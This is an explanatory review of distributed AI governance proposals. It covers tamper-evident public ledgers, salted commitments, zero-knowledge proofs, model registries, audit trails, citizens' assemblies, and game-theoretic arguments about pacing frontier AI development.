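# Distributed governance of AI: public ledgers, citizen oversight and knowledge sharing between companies

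## What it means to distribute the governance of AI

Distributed governance of AI means that several independent bodies share the power to find out what AI companies do, judge it and make them change it. The usual alternative is a central regulator, a public authority with the legal power to demand information from AI companies and restrict them. Some people who favour distribution want public ledgers, which are open records of what AI companies do or claim, built so that nobody can alter old entries unnoticed. Others want ordinary citizens to set rules for AI or review its uses. Several of the largest AI companies have begun to pool what they know about the dangers of their models.

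In 2026 the United States faced this choice in practice. In July the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator, with industry input, to vet AI models for safety, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). A draft executive order then failed to win enough support inside the administration. By late September Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning their own standards body, without government oversight, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). Stan relied on unnamed sources, but OpenAI had already said publicly that it was working on such a body with its rivals, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

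### Frontier models and what outsiders see of them

Most of these proposals concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Because the frontier moves, the label needs a rule for what it covers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as frontier if it trails the state of the art by no more than a year on a broad set of capability tests. It prefers capability to spending or computing power because capability bears more directly on risk. Legislators have preferred to use the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, a figure they can write into a statute. The EU threshold is 10^25 operations, while California and New York set theirs ten times higher, at 10^26 (Rijo, *Explaining frontier model*, 2026).

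Only a handful of companies and states have the computing clusters needed for such training, as Garrido-Merchán notes in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response* (2026) lists six makers as members of that industry body: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. Other makers are not members, including xAI and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba. Epoch AI, a research group, found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed models by four months on average. These open-weight models therefore also count as frontier models under the one-year definition, although Brundage and colleagues limit their own proposals to closed models.

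Outsiders can use these products without learning much about how a company built and tested them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored AI companies on how much they disclose, and the average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used, and what happens once a model is in use. Part of the fall may be because the 2025 edition changed its indicators and added companies. Even so, Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* describes real declines at individual companies (Meta went from 60 to 31) and concludes that disclosure depends mainly on how much each company cares to disclose.

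Some of the secrecy is justified. Companies withhold details of how a model might help someone make a biological weapon, for example, because publishing them could help an attacker. But the same companies also decide which outsiders may test their models, and they grant access one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026). Brundage and colleagues add that companies can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of these assessments. A reader of a favourable outside report therefore cannot easily tell what the testers did not see.

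### To know, to judge, to compel

Scholars of public administration use accountability to test whether anyone really oversees an institution. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens) defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens argues that without at least the possibility of a sanction, an actor is only volunteering information. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) applies this test to AI and finds that today's AI fails it in too many cases.

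Whether the governance of an AI company is distributed depends on who holds three powers. The power to know is the ability to find out what the company does and to check that this information is true. The power to judge is the authority to decide whether the company's conduct is acceptable, which requires a standard and someone entitled to apply it. The power to compel is the ability to make the company act differently, for instance to delay a release or repair a model already in use.

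One body need not hold all three. Bovens points out that an ombudsman can expose mismanagement in a government agency but usually cannot enforce a remedy. Ombudsmen can still be very effective, because parliament presses the minister, who presses the agency. Distributed governance relies on chains of this kind, so its effectiveness depends heavily on whether anyone at the end of the chain can give an order.

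Public ledgers and information sharing give more people access to information about AI. In *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation*, Mushkani (2026) proposes a "Participation Ledger" for AI in public services, which would link each public contribution, such as an incident report, to the resulting change in the AI system. Mushkani also wants participants to have enforceable authority over the system, which a record alone cannot provide. According to Bovens, openness also does not oblige any particular body to examine the facts. Brundage and colleagues hold that companies may legitimately keep many facts that matter for safety confidential, and that only experts can interpret these facts.

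Some writers hope to use the ledger to enforce a community's decisions about AI. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of work that joins AI to blockchains (ledgers that many computers maintain jointly), describes a scheme in which developers put down a deposit and lose it if they fail to prove that they trained a model in line with those decisions. The scheme would bind only developers who agreed to pay the deposit, and the idea is largely untried. The survey found that Inclusive.AI, a project that let underserved groups vote on AI questions, and similar efforts had barely explored what a blockchain could add beyond voting.

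Citizens' bodies spread the power to judge. The best-known form is the citizens' assembly, whose members are chosen by lot, hear evidence and deliberate before making recommendations. DemocracyNext, an organisation that works on such assemblies, counts more than 1,000 assemblies and similar processes worldwide. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* (2026) argues that they are well suited to saying what a society values and how much risk it will accept, since this work does not usually require members to diagnose an urgent technical fault. Bovens would call much of this work participation rather than accountability, because it comes before the conduct in question. An assembly that writes principles for AI sets a standard, but somebody must still check whether a company meets it.

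The table compares five arrangements across the three powers. A transparency log is a public ledger kept by an operator. Outsiders can check the operator using cryptography, without a blockchain. A self-regulatory organisation is a body that an industry runs or funds to set and enforce rules for its members.

| Arrangement | To know | To judge | To compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency log | Anyone can read the entries and detect tampering, but sees only what goes in | None; readers judge for themselves | None |
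| Citizens' assembly | Members depend on the evidence that organisers and witnesses bring | Strong on values and acceptable risk | Usually none, unless an authority binds itself in advance |
| Pool among companies | Detailed, but only for members | Informal, among technical staff | None beyond the terms of the agreement |
| Self-regulatory organisation | As deep as its membership rules allow | Applies standards that it sets itself | Over members only, and strongest with a public authority behind it |
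| Central regulator | Can demand information by law, if it has staff who understand it | Applies standards set by law | Legal orders and penalties |

Most of the distributed proposals have only weak means of compelling compliance, as some of their proponents admit. Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (2026) proposes a global constitution for AI, drawn from mass public consultation, and accepts that it would be "unenforceable by any court". Landemore expects governments and companies to respect it because defectors would damage their reputations and might also lose access to joint safety research and chip supplies. Those penalties, however, need states or companies willing to impose them.

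The companies' planned standards body has the same gap. It is modelled on FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for US brokerage firms, but it would have no equivalent of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the government agency that supervises FINRA. Stan notes that the body's enforcement powers have not been set out. Li Jia (2026), writing in Chinese for the financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that the membership rules are also undecided and that the first round of evaluations would probably leave out Meta and many open-source developers.

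Stock exchanges can also put pressure on companies through their listing rules, though these apply only to companies that list there. The Long-Term Stock Exchange has filed proposed standards with the SEC that would require public reporting and a yearly independent examination of companies' AI safeguards, according to Traders Magazine's *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026).

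The theory behind distributed governance gives little support to purely voluntary schemes. Much of it comes from the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that their users had managed for generations without a central authority. Garrido-Merchán lists the features Ostrom found in the systems that lasted, including monitoring, sanctions that rise with the offence, and a clear boundary between members and outsiders. The people affected by a frontier model are not a clearly bounded group, so the analogy between these systems and AI governance is weaker than its proponents suggest.

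A central regulator can give orders, but it may not know enough to give the right ones. Brundage and colleagues observe that most governments struggle to hire and keep people who can examine frontier models. They therefore propose that private auditors examine the companies, while governments set minimum requirements for the auditors and punish negligent ones.

### Sharing, reporting and auditing

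Information sharing, incident reporting and auditing are easily confused ways of getting information out of an AI company. Suppose a company's engineers discover a new "jailbreak", a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards. Warning engineers at rival companies is information sharing. If a criminal has already used the jailbreak to cause a harm that the law defines, and the company has to notify an authority, that is incident reporting. If outside specialists test whether the company's fix works as it claims, they are carrying out part of an audit.

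Information sharing is continuous and mostly voluntary, as it is under the agreement that the Frontier Model Forum's members signed in March 2025. Information passes in several directions, ideally before anyone is harmed. Incident reports, by contrast, go from the company to the authority, usually because the law requires them. What companies must report therefore depends on how the law defines an incident. The Forum wants narrow definitions, with near misses left to voluntary channels, and warns that companies will tell each other less if doing so can trigger a legal duty to report. Its members have a stake in narrow definitions because they would have to file those reports, but the warning may still be right.

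An audit can begin before a company volunteers information or something goes wrong. Brundage and colleagues define it as a rigorous third-party check of a company's safety and security claims, and of its systems and practices against relevant standards, with deep and secure access to non-public information. They grade audits on four levels by how much the auditor must still take on trust. The lowest level matches the best of current practice. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. Auditors judge a company's practices as well as gathering information about them, but the company can ignore a bad report unless a regulator, an insurer or a large customer acts on it.

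### Decentralised AI is a different matter

Distributed governance is about who oversees AI, while decentralised AI is about many people training a model together or running it on their own machines. In federated learning, for example, participants train a shared model without sharing their raw data. Either can exist without the other. A company can run a model in a single data centre while auditors, citizens and readers of a public log monitor it, and thousands of people can run copies of a model that nobody oversees.

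Decentralising AI and distributing its governance affect each other. *Co-Governance and the Future of AI Regulation*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, describes how outside developers made a version of Meta's Llama 2 without its safety features. An order to the original developer cannot recall such copies once they are in circulation, so decentralised AI weakens the power to compel those who hold it. The chapter nevertheless takes public support for open models as a sign that people want power over AI spread more widely. It argues for regulation in which citizens share decision-making authority, help to set the agenda and keep meeting over months or years.

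### Four positions

Mushkani and other advocates of public records argue that outsiders should be able to trace what AI developers do with other people's contributions and decisions, rather than take the developers' word for it. Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) made the case for choosing citizens by lot in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*. Landemore has since argued that the public must have a say before consequential decisions about AI are made, not just be protected by experts. The Frontier Model Forum holds that companies building frontier models can make them safer by sharing what they know, if the terms for sharing are narrow and legally safe. Steele (2026) argues in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...* that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow part but cannot replace public oversight.

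## The case for public records of what AI companies do

Regulators, customers, insurers and, after an accident, lawyers now ask organisations that use AI the same questions: which AI systems they run, what data goes into them, on what authority, and who is accountable for the results. Organisations usually answer with a spreadsheet, a questionnaire or a policy document. Reilly (2026), in *Verifiable AI Governance and Data Privacy Records*, points out that nothing ties such an answer to a date or stops the organisation from rewriting it after an incident to show precautions it never took. Reilly's text is a one-author draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. It is not itself a standard, but it clearly states the core of the case for public records.

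The argument is stronger for companies that build frontier models. Suppose a company promises to hold back any model that scores above a certain level on a test of dangerous abilities, and a year later its newest model scores above that level. If only the company holds the record of the promise, it can claim that the level was always higher or that the promise covered a different kind of model. A public record that the company cannot alter unnoticed would let a journalist, an employee, a rival or a court compare the wording of the promise with what the company did, without needing the company's permission or having to trust its archive.

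Proponents ask people to accept only that a statement existed in a given form at a given time, under a given signature, not that the company is safe. Reilly concedes that a register cannot detect a determined liar, but it can record who made a false statement and when.

Web archives do part of this job for documents that a company has already published. A public ledger adds most when the company is not yet ready to publish something, or when a dispute depends on which of two things came first.

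### How a log exposes tampering

The method starts with a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short number called its hash. A common function, SHA-256, produces a 32-byte hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. Someone who kept a file's hash can therefore check later whether a file is the one they saw.

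If a log published a separate hash for every entry, readers would have to keep them all. A Merkle tree reduces them to one. The log's operator hashes each entry, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until a single hash remains, called the root or tree head. With eight entries, E1 to E8, the tree looks like this:

```
                    root
               /           \
       h1234                   h5678
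      /     \                 /     \
  h12         h34         h56         h78
  /  \        /  \        /  \        /  \
h1    h2    h3    h4    h5    h6    h7    h8
E1    E2    E3    E4    E5    E6    E7    E8
```

Here h3 is the hash of entry 3, h34 is the hash of h3 and h4 joined, and so on up to the root. A change to entry 3 changes h3, h34, h1234 and the root. The root therefore serves as a snapshot of the whole log, as transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* explains in a guide to the logging software Trillian.

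An inclusion proof lets someone check that a particular entry is in the log without seeing any other entry. Suppose a reporter has the root and a copy of a safety policy that the company says is entry 3. The operator supplies the hashes h4, h12 and h5678. The reporter hashes the policy to get h3, combines h3 with h4 to get h34, combines h12 with h34 to get h1234, and combines h1234 with h5678. If the result equals the root, the log contains that policy, word for word.

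Each extra level of the tree doubles the number of entries it can hold but adds only one hash to the proof. Twenty levels hold 1,048,576 entries, so an inclusion proof in a log of a million entries needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. *Right to History* (2026), which proposes logging the actions of AI agents in this way, cites Crosby and Wallach's demonstration that a log of 80 million events needs only 3 kilobytes of proof.

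A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added entries to the end of the log. Suppose the reporter saved the root when the log had six entries, which was the hash of h1234 and h56. When the log reaches eight entries, the operator supplies h1234, h56 and h78. The reporter hashes h1234 with h56 and checks the result against the old root. The reporter then hashes h56 with h78 to get h5678, hashes h1234 with h5678, and checks the result against the new root. If both match, the first six entries are unaltered and in the same order.

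A consistency proof works only if someone other than the operator has kept an old root. Otherwise the operator can change an entry, recompute the tree and present the result as the original. An operator could also keep two versions of the log, one for the regulator and one for everybody else, each consistent with its own earlier versions. Independent monitors guard against both by downloading every new entry, keeping the roots and comparing them with those held by other monitors. Because the operator signs each root, it cannot deny having issued two conflicting roots for a log of the same length, and these are evidence of cheating.

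A company that signs its own log and shows the roots to nobody gets little of this protection. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) presents a system that records the policy decisions of AI software. The paper classes the system's log as local evidence rather than transparency, because the system has no public service and no outside witnesses.

Most of these proposals are modelled on Certificate Transparency, which logs the certificates that websites use to prove their identity to browsers. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, describes a plan for browsers to eventually refuse any certificate that is missing from the logs, which would force issuers to log them all. Cryptography protects entries once they are in the log but doesn't make anyone add them, so a log for AI companies would also need some equivalent of the browser, able to refuse whatever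 has not been logged.

### What an AI company could record

The smallest useful entry is a model's fingerprint, a hash of the file containing its weights (the numbers set during training). If an auditor logs the fingerprint of the model it tested and the company logs the fingerprint of each model it releases, a mismatch shows that the public is using something the auditor did not test. Anyone can check an open-weight model by hashing their own copy, and *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* counts this among the things a public ledger does well. Checking a closed model requires access to the company's servers. The fingerprint also does not measure how much a model has changed, since a trivial repair and a complete retraining both produce a new hash.

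Recording test plans may be a better use of a log, because the log can prove that a plan came before the results. If a company ran thirty safety tests and published only the ten it passed, readers couldn't tell from its report that it had run more than ten. If it had logged its plan beforehand, with all thirty tests and their pass marks, they would notice that twenty were missing.

Companies could log their safety policies the way operators log their uses of data in Reilly's register. To change an entry, an operator adds a revision that refers to the old version, which stays in place. The operator must record any new purpose before using data for it, so readers can tell from the dates whether a revision was late.

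Incidents and deployments can go into the same log. Reilly proposes that the operator publish a new root of the log every day, and immediately after recording an incident or taking a system out of service. The operator would also deposit the roots with outside timestamping and archive services. It could then no longer reword its account of an incident, although it could still delay writing one.

The obvious weakness of a register is that systems can be left out of it. Reilly proposes a signed statement, ideally every quarter, of what the register covers, how many systems it lists, how the operator looks for systems that belong in it, and which gaps the operator knows about. A system found outside the register would then contradict a signed claim, but outsiders still have to find it by other means. Reilly suggests comparing the register with spending on suppliers and with network traffic,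 but the public cannot see either at an AI company.

### Committing to a secret

A company can put a secret on record before revealing it. It publishes a hash of the secret, called a commitment, and reveals the secret later. Anyone can then hash the revealed text and check that the result matches the published hash.

A bare hash is not safe for short secrets. Suppose a company commits to a pass mark between 0 and 100 for a test of dangerous abilities. An outsider could hash all 101 possible marks and see which one matches. The company therefore adds a salt, a long random number that it keeps private. Reilly's formula is:

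c = H(n ‖ 0 ‖ s ‖ 0 ‖ v)

Here c is the commitment, H the hash function, n the name of the field, s a salt of at least 128 bits, and v the value, while ‖ joins two strings with a zero byte between them. With 2^128 possible salts for each mark, finding the mark by guessing is infeasible. To open the commitment, the company hands over the salt and the value. It cannot pretend that the pass mark was different, because it would have to find another input with the same hash.

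Reilly applies this to each field of a record separately and arranges the commitments in a small Merkle tree. The company can then open one field for one reader without opening the others. A regulator might see the pass mark and the date of the test, for example, while the questions stay secret. The company signs each disclosure along with the recipient's name, which makes a leak traceable.

This partly answers the objection that public records would help attackers or competitors. But the company doesn't have to reveal what it recorded, and if it refuses, outsiders know only that it recorded something on a certain date. Reilly also lets a company destroy the salt and the value to erase personal data without breaking the log. A company could destroy awkward evidence in the same way. The log would show the erasure, but only a duty to keep the material, and someone able to enforce it, would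 prevent the loss.

### Proving a claim without opening the secret

A company can use a zero-knowledge proof to prove something about a secret, such as the weights of its best model. The company publishes a commitment to the weights, a commitment to the input, the model's output and a short proof. Anyone can check the proof against those public values to confirm that the committed model produced that output from that input, without learning anything about the weights. A company could use such proofs to show that the model answering its customers is the one an auditor examined.

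A proof takes little computing to check but a lot to produce. Software has to translate the model's entire computation into a form the proof system can handle, and some of a language model's operations are hard to translate. The computing required grows with the length of the text and the width of the model. Many systems also replace the model's ordinary arithmetic with whole numbers or fixed-point numbers, so the proof applies to a slightly different version of the model. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* concludes that proofs for realistic language models are becoming more practical, but that the tools are still at an early stage and cannot simply replace ordinary high-volume service. On that assessment, a frontier company could not attach a proof to every answer, but it might manage a small sample. Outsiders would have to choose that sample after the company had committed to all its answers.

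Proving how a company trained a model is even harder. Training takes orders of magnitude more computation than answering a question, and it usually involves randomness, so even someone with the full training recipe generally cannot reproduce the same weights.

Secure hardware is a cheaper substitute. Some processors have a sealed area that measures the software loaded into it and signs a statement of what it ran. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes how a funding agency could use such a processor to assess applications and put the signed statements in a log modelled on Certificate Transparency. Anyone with the statement, the list of approved components and the chip maker's certificates could check that the agency used the approved model, scoring guide and prompt, and that nobody altered the output, though they would have to trust the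 chip maker instead of the agency.

Neither method shows that the model is safe. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* notes that even someone who has the weights has no generally effective way to find a hidden backdoor in them. These methods can link an auditor's findings to the right model, but an auditor still has to produce those findings.

### Who would keep the records

*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes that each national government keep a database of frontier models. Developers would have to register a model before releasing it to the public, and confirm or update the entry twice a year. The entry would cover the model's size, the computing power and data used to train it, the security around it, the developer's own test results and its arrangements for monitoring the model after release. The paper rules out licensing, so registration would inform the government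 without giving it a veto. The public could look up whether a model is registered, but most of the entry would stay confidential, so in that respect the registry is closer to a central regulator's filing system than to a public ledger.

The proposed enforcement is more distributed, because businesses would have to check that any frontier model they use is registered or face fines. A phone maker or search engine company would ask its AI supplier for proof of registration, much as a browser requires a logged certificate. McKernon and colleagues also propose fines for developers, but they prefer to rely on checks by businesses because these need fewer government inspectors. They expect the checks to work best between businesses, since prosecuting individual users would waste public money. They also suggest giving registered models a digital certificate like the one behind the padlock in a web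 browser. If the government put those certificates in a public log, it could not quietly backdate or remove one either.

*Towards AI Transparency and Accountability*, by Buckley, Byrne and colleagues, proposes registers that would let the public compare AI products across borders. Each jurisdiction would run its own register under its own rules, but an AI system would have the same identification number in all of them. The registers would hold the results of standard tests for each use. For hiring software, a reader might see that one product relies directly on an applicant's race while another relies on the postcode, which can stand in for race. Developers would know the purpose and structure of the automated tests in advance but not the questions. This design reveals more than the one from McKernon and colleagues, although each jurisdiction would decide how much to publish.

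Both kinds of register describe a finished product. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes that organisations record how they arrived at it. The paper imagines a bank whose chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. Investigators need to know which version was running that day, what instructions it had and who had approved it, but that information is scattered across emails and configuration files. An audit trail would put training runs, tests, releases and incidents in one sequence with human decisions, including waivers that allowed exceptions to the normal controls. A regulator would probably care most about the waivers, because each one records who accepted a risk and why.

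Ojewale and colleagues have published a small open-source program that does this. Each entry contains the hash of the one before it, so a change in the middle breaks every later link. This hash chain is simpler than a Merkle tree but slower to check, because the auditor has to replay it from the start. The organisation also holds the whole chain and could rebuild it after making a change, unless someone outside has kept a recent hash. Ojewale and colleagues therefore suggest that organisations lodge hashes with an outside service. Companies that will not share their logs could exchange signed references to particular entries, so that the bank's auditor could link its records to those of the model's maker without reading them. Ojewale and colleagues accept that a sequence of events does not show what caused the harm.

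The Participation Ledger tracks what the public contributed. In Mushkani's example, residents notice that an image generator used in a consultation about a waterfront leaves out wheelchair-accessible paths. The ledger would record their complaint, the developers' repair, and a test that anyone can repeat on later versions. If an update failed the test, a community representative could issue a "voucher" that pauses the feature until the developers fix it. The residents who supplied the test would earn credits, which the public body could turn into payment.

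Mushkani checked the public documents of four participatory urban planning projects for the information such a ledger would need. None fully documented how specific contributions led to specific changes, and only one set out its terms for paying participants. This supports the complaint that public input is often hard to trace, though the sample is small and Mushkani used only published documents. Nobody has yet used the ledger in a working public service. A voucher would also bind only the body that agreed to honour it, so a city could pause its own use of a model but could not make the AI company withdraw it elsewhere.

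Blockchain schemes hold money in advance in a smart contract, instead of relying on an agreement to honour a request. A smart contract is a program that all the computers in the blockchain run. In one version, a company puts down a deposit, runs its model and posts only the result. For a limited time, others who have put down deposits can rerun the computation and dispute the result.

The smart contract cannot settle the dispute by running the whole model, because every computer in the network would have to repeat the work. Instead, both sides submit the state of the computation at the halfway point. If they agree, the error is in the second half, and if they disagree, it is in the first. The contract keeps halving the disputed part until a single step remains, which it runs itself. A computation of a trillion steps takes about 40 halvings. The side that was wrong then loses its deposit,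 without a court or regulator being involved.

This procedure assumes that honest computers always get the same result, but the chips that run AI models can round numbers differently. Newer schemes either fix the order of the arithmetic or allow small differences in the results. A harder problem for frontier companies is that challengers need the model to rerun it. *OVIG* (2026), which applies a related method to training, puts only the Merkle roots of the starting model and the data on the blockchain, but it requires both the model and the data to be public. A company that keeps its weights secret could not take part, so automatic penalties of this kind suit open models better than closed ones.

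| Design | Who keeps the record | What outsiders see | If a company does not comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| National registry (McKernon and colleagues) | National government | Whether a model is registered | Business customers must stop using the model; fines |
| Linked registers (Buckley and colleagues) | An AI office in each jurisdiction | Comparable test results, as far as each office allows | Depends on local law |
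| Audit trail (Ojewale and colleagues) | The organisation itself | Signed references; auditors with access see more | Nothing, unless a law or contract requires the trail |
| Participation Ledger (Mushkani) | The public body that uses the system | What became of public input, within privacy limits | The body can pause its own use |
| Blockchain with deposits (*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*) | Many computers jointly | Commitments, results and disputes | The company loses its deposit, if it has joined |

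### When a blockchain is worth having

Many blockchain proposals use the blockchain only to store a Merkle root. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026), for instance, keeps a machine-learning system's detailed logs private and posts one root for each batch. The blockchain provides a date and a public copy of the root. A log with one operator gives the same assurance if independent monitors keep copies of its roots. Mushkani similarly concludes that the Participation Ledger needs no public blockchain and could run as a signed log whose operator periodically deposits a hash elsewhere.

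A blockchain has an advantage over a log with a single operator when the parties cannot agree on who that operator should be, or fear that it will refuse entries. Monitors can prove that an operator altered an entry, but they may never learn that it refused one. This problem might affect a log in which employees report incidents at their own company, or one shared by companies in rival countries. A well-run blockchain keeps accepting entries even when hostile parties control some of its computers. However, some blockchains have had repeated outages, so the advantage depends on which one the parties choose.

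The other good reason is to make a penalty automatic, but a smart contract can act only on facts that it can check. For anything outside the blockchain, it relies on a service called an oracle, which can show that data came from a particular website but not that the data is true. An oracle cannot settle whether a company tested a model adequately before release, because that is a matter of judgement. If the parties have to appoint people to decide that question, those people can also order the company to pay, so an ordinary contract with a deposit would work just as well.

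## The case for giving randomly chosen citizens a say

A public record can show what an AI company did, but people still have to decide whether it was acceptable. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs, want citizens' assemblies to make some of those decisions. Organisers would choose the members at random, a method called sortition.

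### Questions that experts cannot settle

Experts can estimate how likely a new model is to help a criminal break into a hospital's computers, and how much it might speed up medical research. Their expertise doesn't determine how much danger is worth accepting for how much benefit. AI companies now largely decide this for everyone. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in autumn 2026 that the world should "accept some bad things happening" for the sake of AI's benefits and people's agency, and presented this as a difference from Anthropic. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, objects that nobody elected Altman to make that choice. Siu (2025), in *Let the Public Govern AI*, similarly criticises Meta, where a small group wrote the internal guidelines for AI behaviour behind closed doors.

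Landemore thinks that experts who warn about AI often overlook the public too. In July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers called on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to steer AI so that it benefits society. Landemore points out that their statement describes society as benefiting from AI but not as helping to steer it.

Polls show that much of the public disagrees with the people in charge. Austin cites one in which 63% of Americans favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction, and another in which 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed AI down. But such answers don't settle how long a pause should last or which safeguards should end it. Frazier (2026) notes in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* that polls indicate only broadly how the public might judge particular proposals. An assembly is meant to find out what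 a similar mix of people would think after studying the question.

Elected politicians could study the issue too, but they have elections to win. In Denizen's podcast episode *Citizen's Assemblies with Claudia Chwalisz*, Chwalisz argues that assembly members chosen by lot have no campaign to pay for and no re-election to think about, so lobbyists have less influence over them. However, voters cannot remove these members, and lobbyists can also try to influence the organisers, who choose what the members read and whom they hear.

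AIRA, a proposal for a global AI regulator run by randomly chosen citizens, also argues that people from different backgrounds see different parts of reality, so together they should form a more accurate picture than a uniform group of experts. This is plausible for questions such as how hiring software treats applicants, where the citizens may have relevant experience, but much less plausible for questions such as whether a company has contained a dangerous model securely.

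*Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* presents assemblies as a response to a longer-term danger. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine have warned that once AI can replace human labour, powerful people will lose their reasons to invest in everyone else, much as rulers with oil revenue can ignore their citizens. But rulers who no longer need their citizens would have little reason to obey an assembly, unless it had already gained legal powers.

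### How organisers choose and run an assembly

A simple lottery among volunteers would produce a skewed assembly, because some kinds of people volunteer more readily than others. Organisers therefore usually draw lots twice. They invite thousands of randomly chosen households, then draw the members from those who accept, using quotas for traits such as age, sex, region and education. This method is called stratified sortition.

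Suppose one adult in five has a degree, but half of the 1,000 people who accept an invitation do. A simple draw for 100 seats would select about 50 graduates. A quota of 20 graduates would make the assembly match the country on education, but it would give each graduate who volunteered a 4% chance of a seat (20 seats for 500 people) and each non-graduate a 16% chance (80 seats for 500 people).

Quotas cannot correct for traits that organisers do not measure. People who will give up several weekends to discuss AI may be more interested in technology, or more trusting of institutions, than neighbours of the same age and education. Chance can also exclude small minorities. A group that makes up 1% of the population has a 37% chance of getting no seat in a random draw of 100.

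The members usually begin by reading briefings and questioning specialists and people with a stake in the outcome. They then deliberate in small groups, with facilitators who try to stop a few confident speakers from dominating. They draft recommendations, vote on them and publish a report. In a well-run process, the authority that convened the assembly answers each recommendation in public. Organisers can sway the result at any stage, most easily by choosing the question and the witnesses.

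This format has kept most assemblies to tens or hundreds of people. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that AI tools that summarise discussion could let tens of thousands take part while still talking in small groups. Landemore supports such tools but warns that they are not neutral. *The Economist* compared 25 frontier models with a survey of 88 countries and found that the models' values were often more extreme than the average respondent's. An essay by Liz Barry and Joseph Gubbels in the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* criticises the more radical shortcut of replacing citizens with AI simulations of them.

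### Slowing AI as a stag hunt

Landemore and Tang also want citizens to help rivals trust each other. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for AI models to improve more slowly and promised to give independent evaluators continuing, employee-like access to the company's systems. Altman made the same promise within hours. Landemore and Tang (2026) argue in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* that agreement among company heads does not stop the race, because the companies compete inside a wider race between the United States and China. American companies and officials resist binding rules mainly by arguing that China would win if they slowed down, an excuse they would lose if the wider race ended.

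Landemore and Tang compare both races to a stag hunt, a problem that game theorists take from a parable by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if all of them keep to their posts. Any of them could leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal, and the others would then go hungry. Every hunter prefers a share of the stag and chases the hare only if he stops trusting the others to stay. The stag stands for slowing AI long enough to make it safe, and the hare for the lead that a company or country can gain by racing on.

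An example with two companies shows the problem. Each either paces itself or races, and the table gives illustrative scores for one company's results.

| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company paces** | 4 | 0 |
| **Company races** | 3 | 3 |

Suppose the company thinks its rival will pace with probability *p*. Pacing is then worth 4*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 4*p* on average, while racing is worth 3 whatever the rival does. The company does better by pacing only if 4*p* > 3, so *p* must be above 3/4. If both companies put the probability at 70%, both will race and score 3, although they would each score 4 if both paced. They race because neither is sure enough that the other will pace, even though neither wants to beat the other.

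Better information can therefore change the outcome without any penalty. If inspections raise *p* from 70% to 90%, pacing is worth 3.6 and both companies slow down. Fear of disaster also helps. If the companies come to value racing at 2, *p* needs to exceed only 1/2.

Agreement gets harder with more competitors, because a single defector is enough to make cooperation fail. To be 75% confident that five rivals who decide independently will all pace, a company would have to think each one more than 94% likely to do so, since 0.944^5 is about 0.75. A scheme that leaves out even one serious competitor may therefore fail to reassure any of the others.

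Landemore and Tang conclude that the solution is assurance rather than coercion, and that assurance requires verification and a witness every side believes. The evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could do the verifying. But the companies would hire these evaluators and set the risk thresholds they apply, so the evaluators' reports could not reassure a rival, let alone a rival government. Landemore and Tang look to a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of frontier AI companies and national governments.

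It would be hard to make a global citizens' assembly independent of governments. If seats were allocated by population, an assembly of 100 would have about 17 members from China, 18 from India and four from the United States. Organisers could hardly recruit in China without the government's cooperation, and American officials might then doubt that the Chinese members were free to speak.

### When assurance is not enough

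The argument also assumes that a company gains nothing extra by racing while its rival paces. Suppose that racing against a pacing rival is worth 5 instead of 3, and the other scores stay the same. Racing is now worth 5*p* + 3(1 − *p*) = 3 + 2*p*, which is more than 4*p* for every value of *p*. Even a company that is certain its rival will pace scores 5 by racing and only 4 by pacing. The result is a prisoner's dilemma in which both companies race and score 3, however sure each is that the other will pace.

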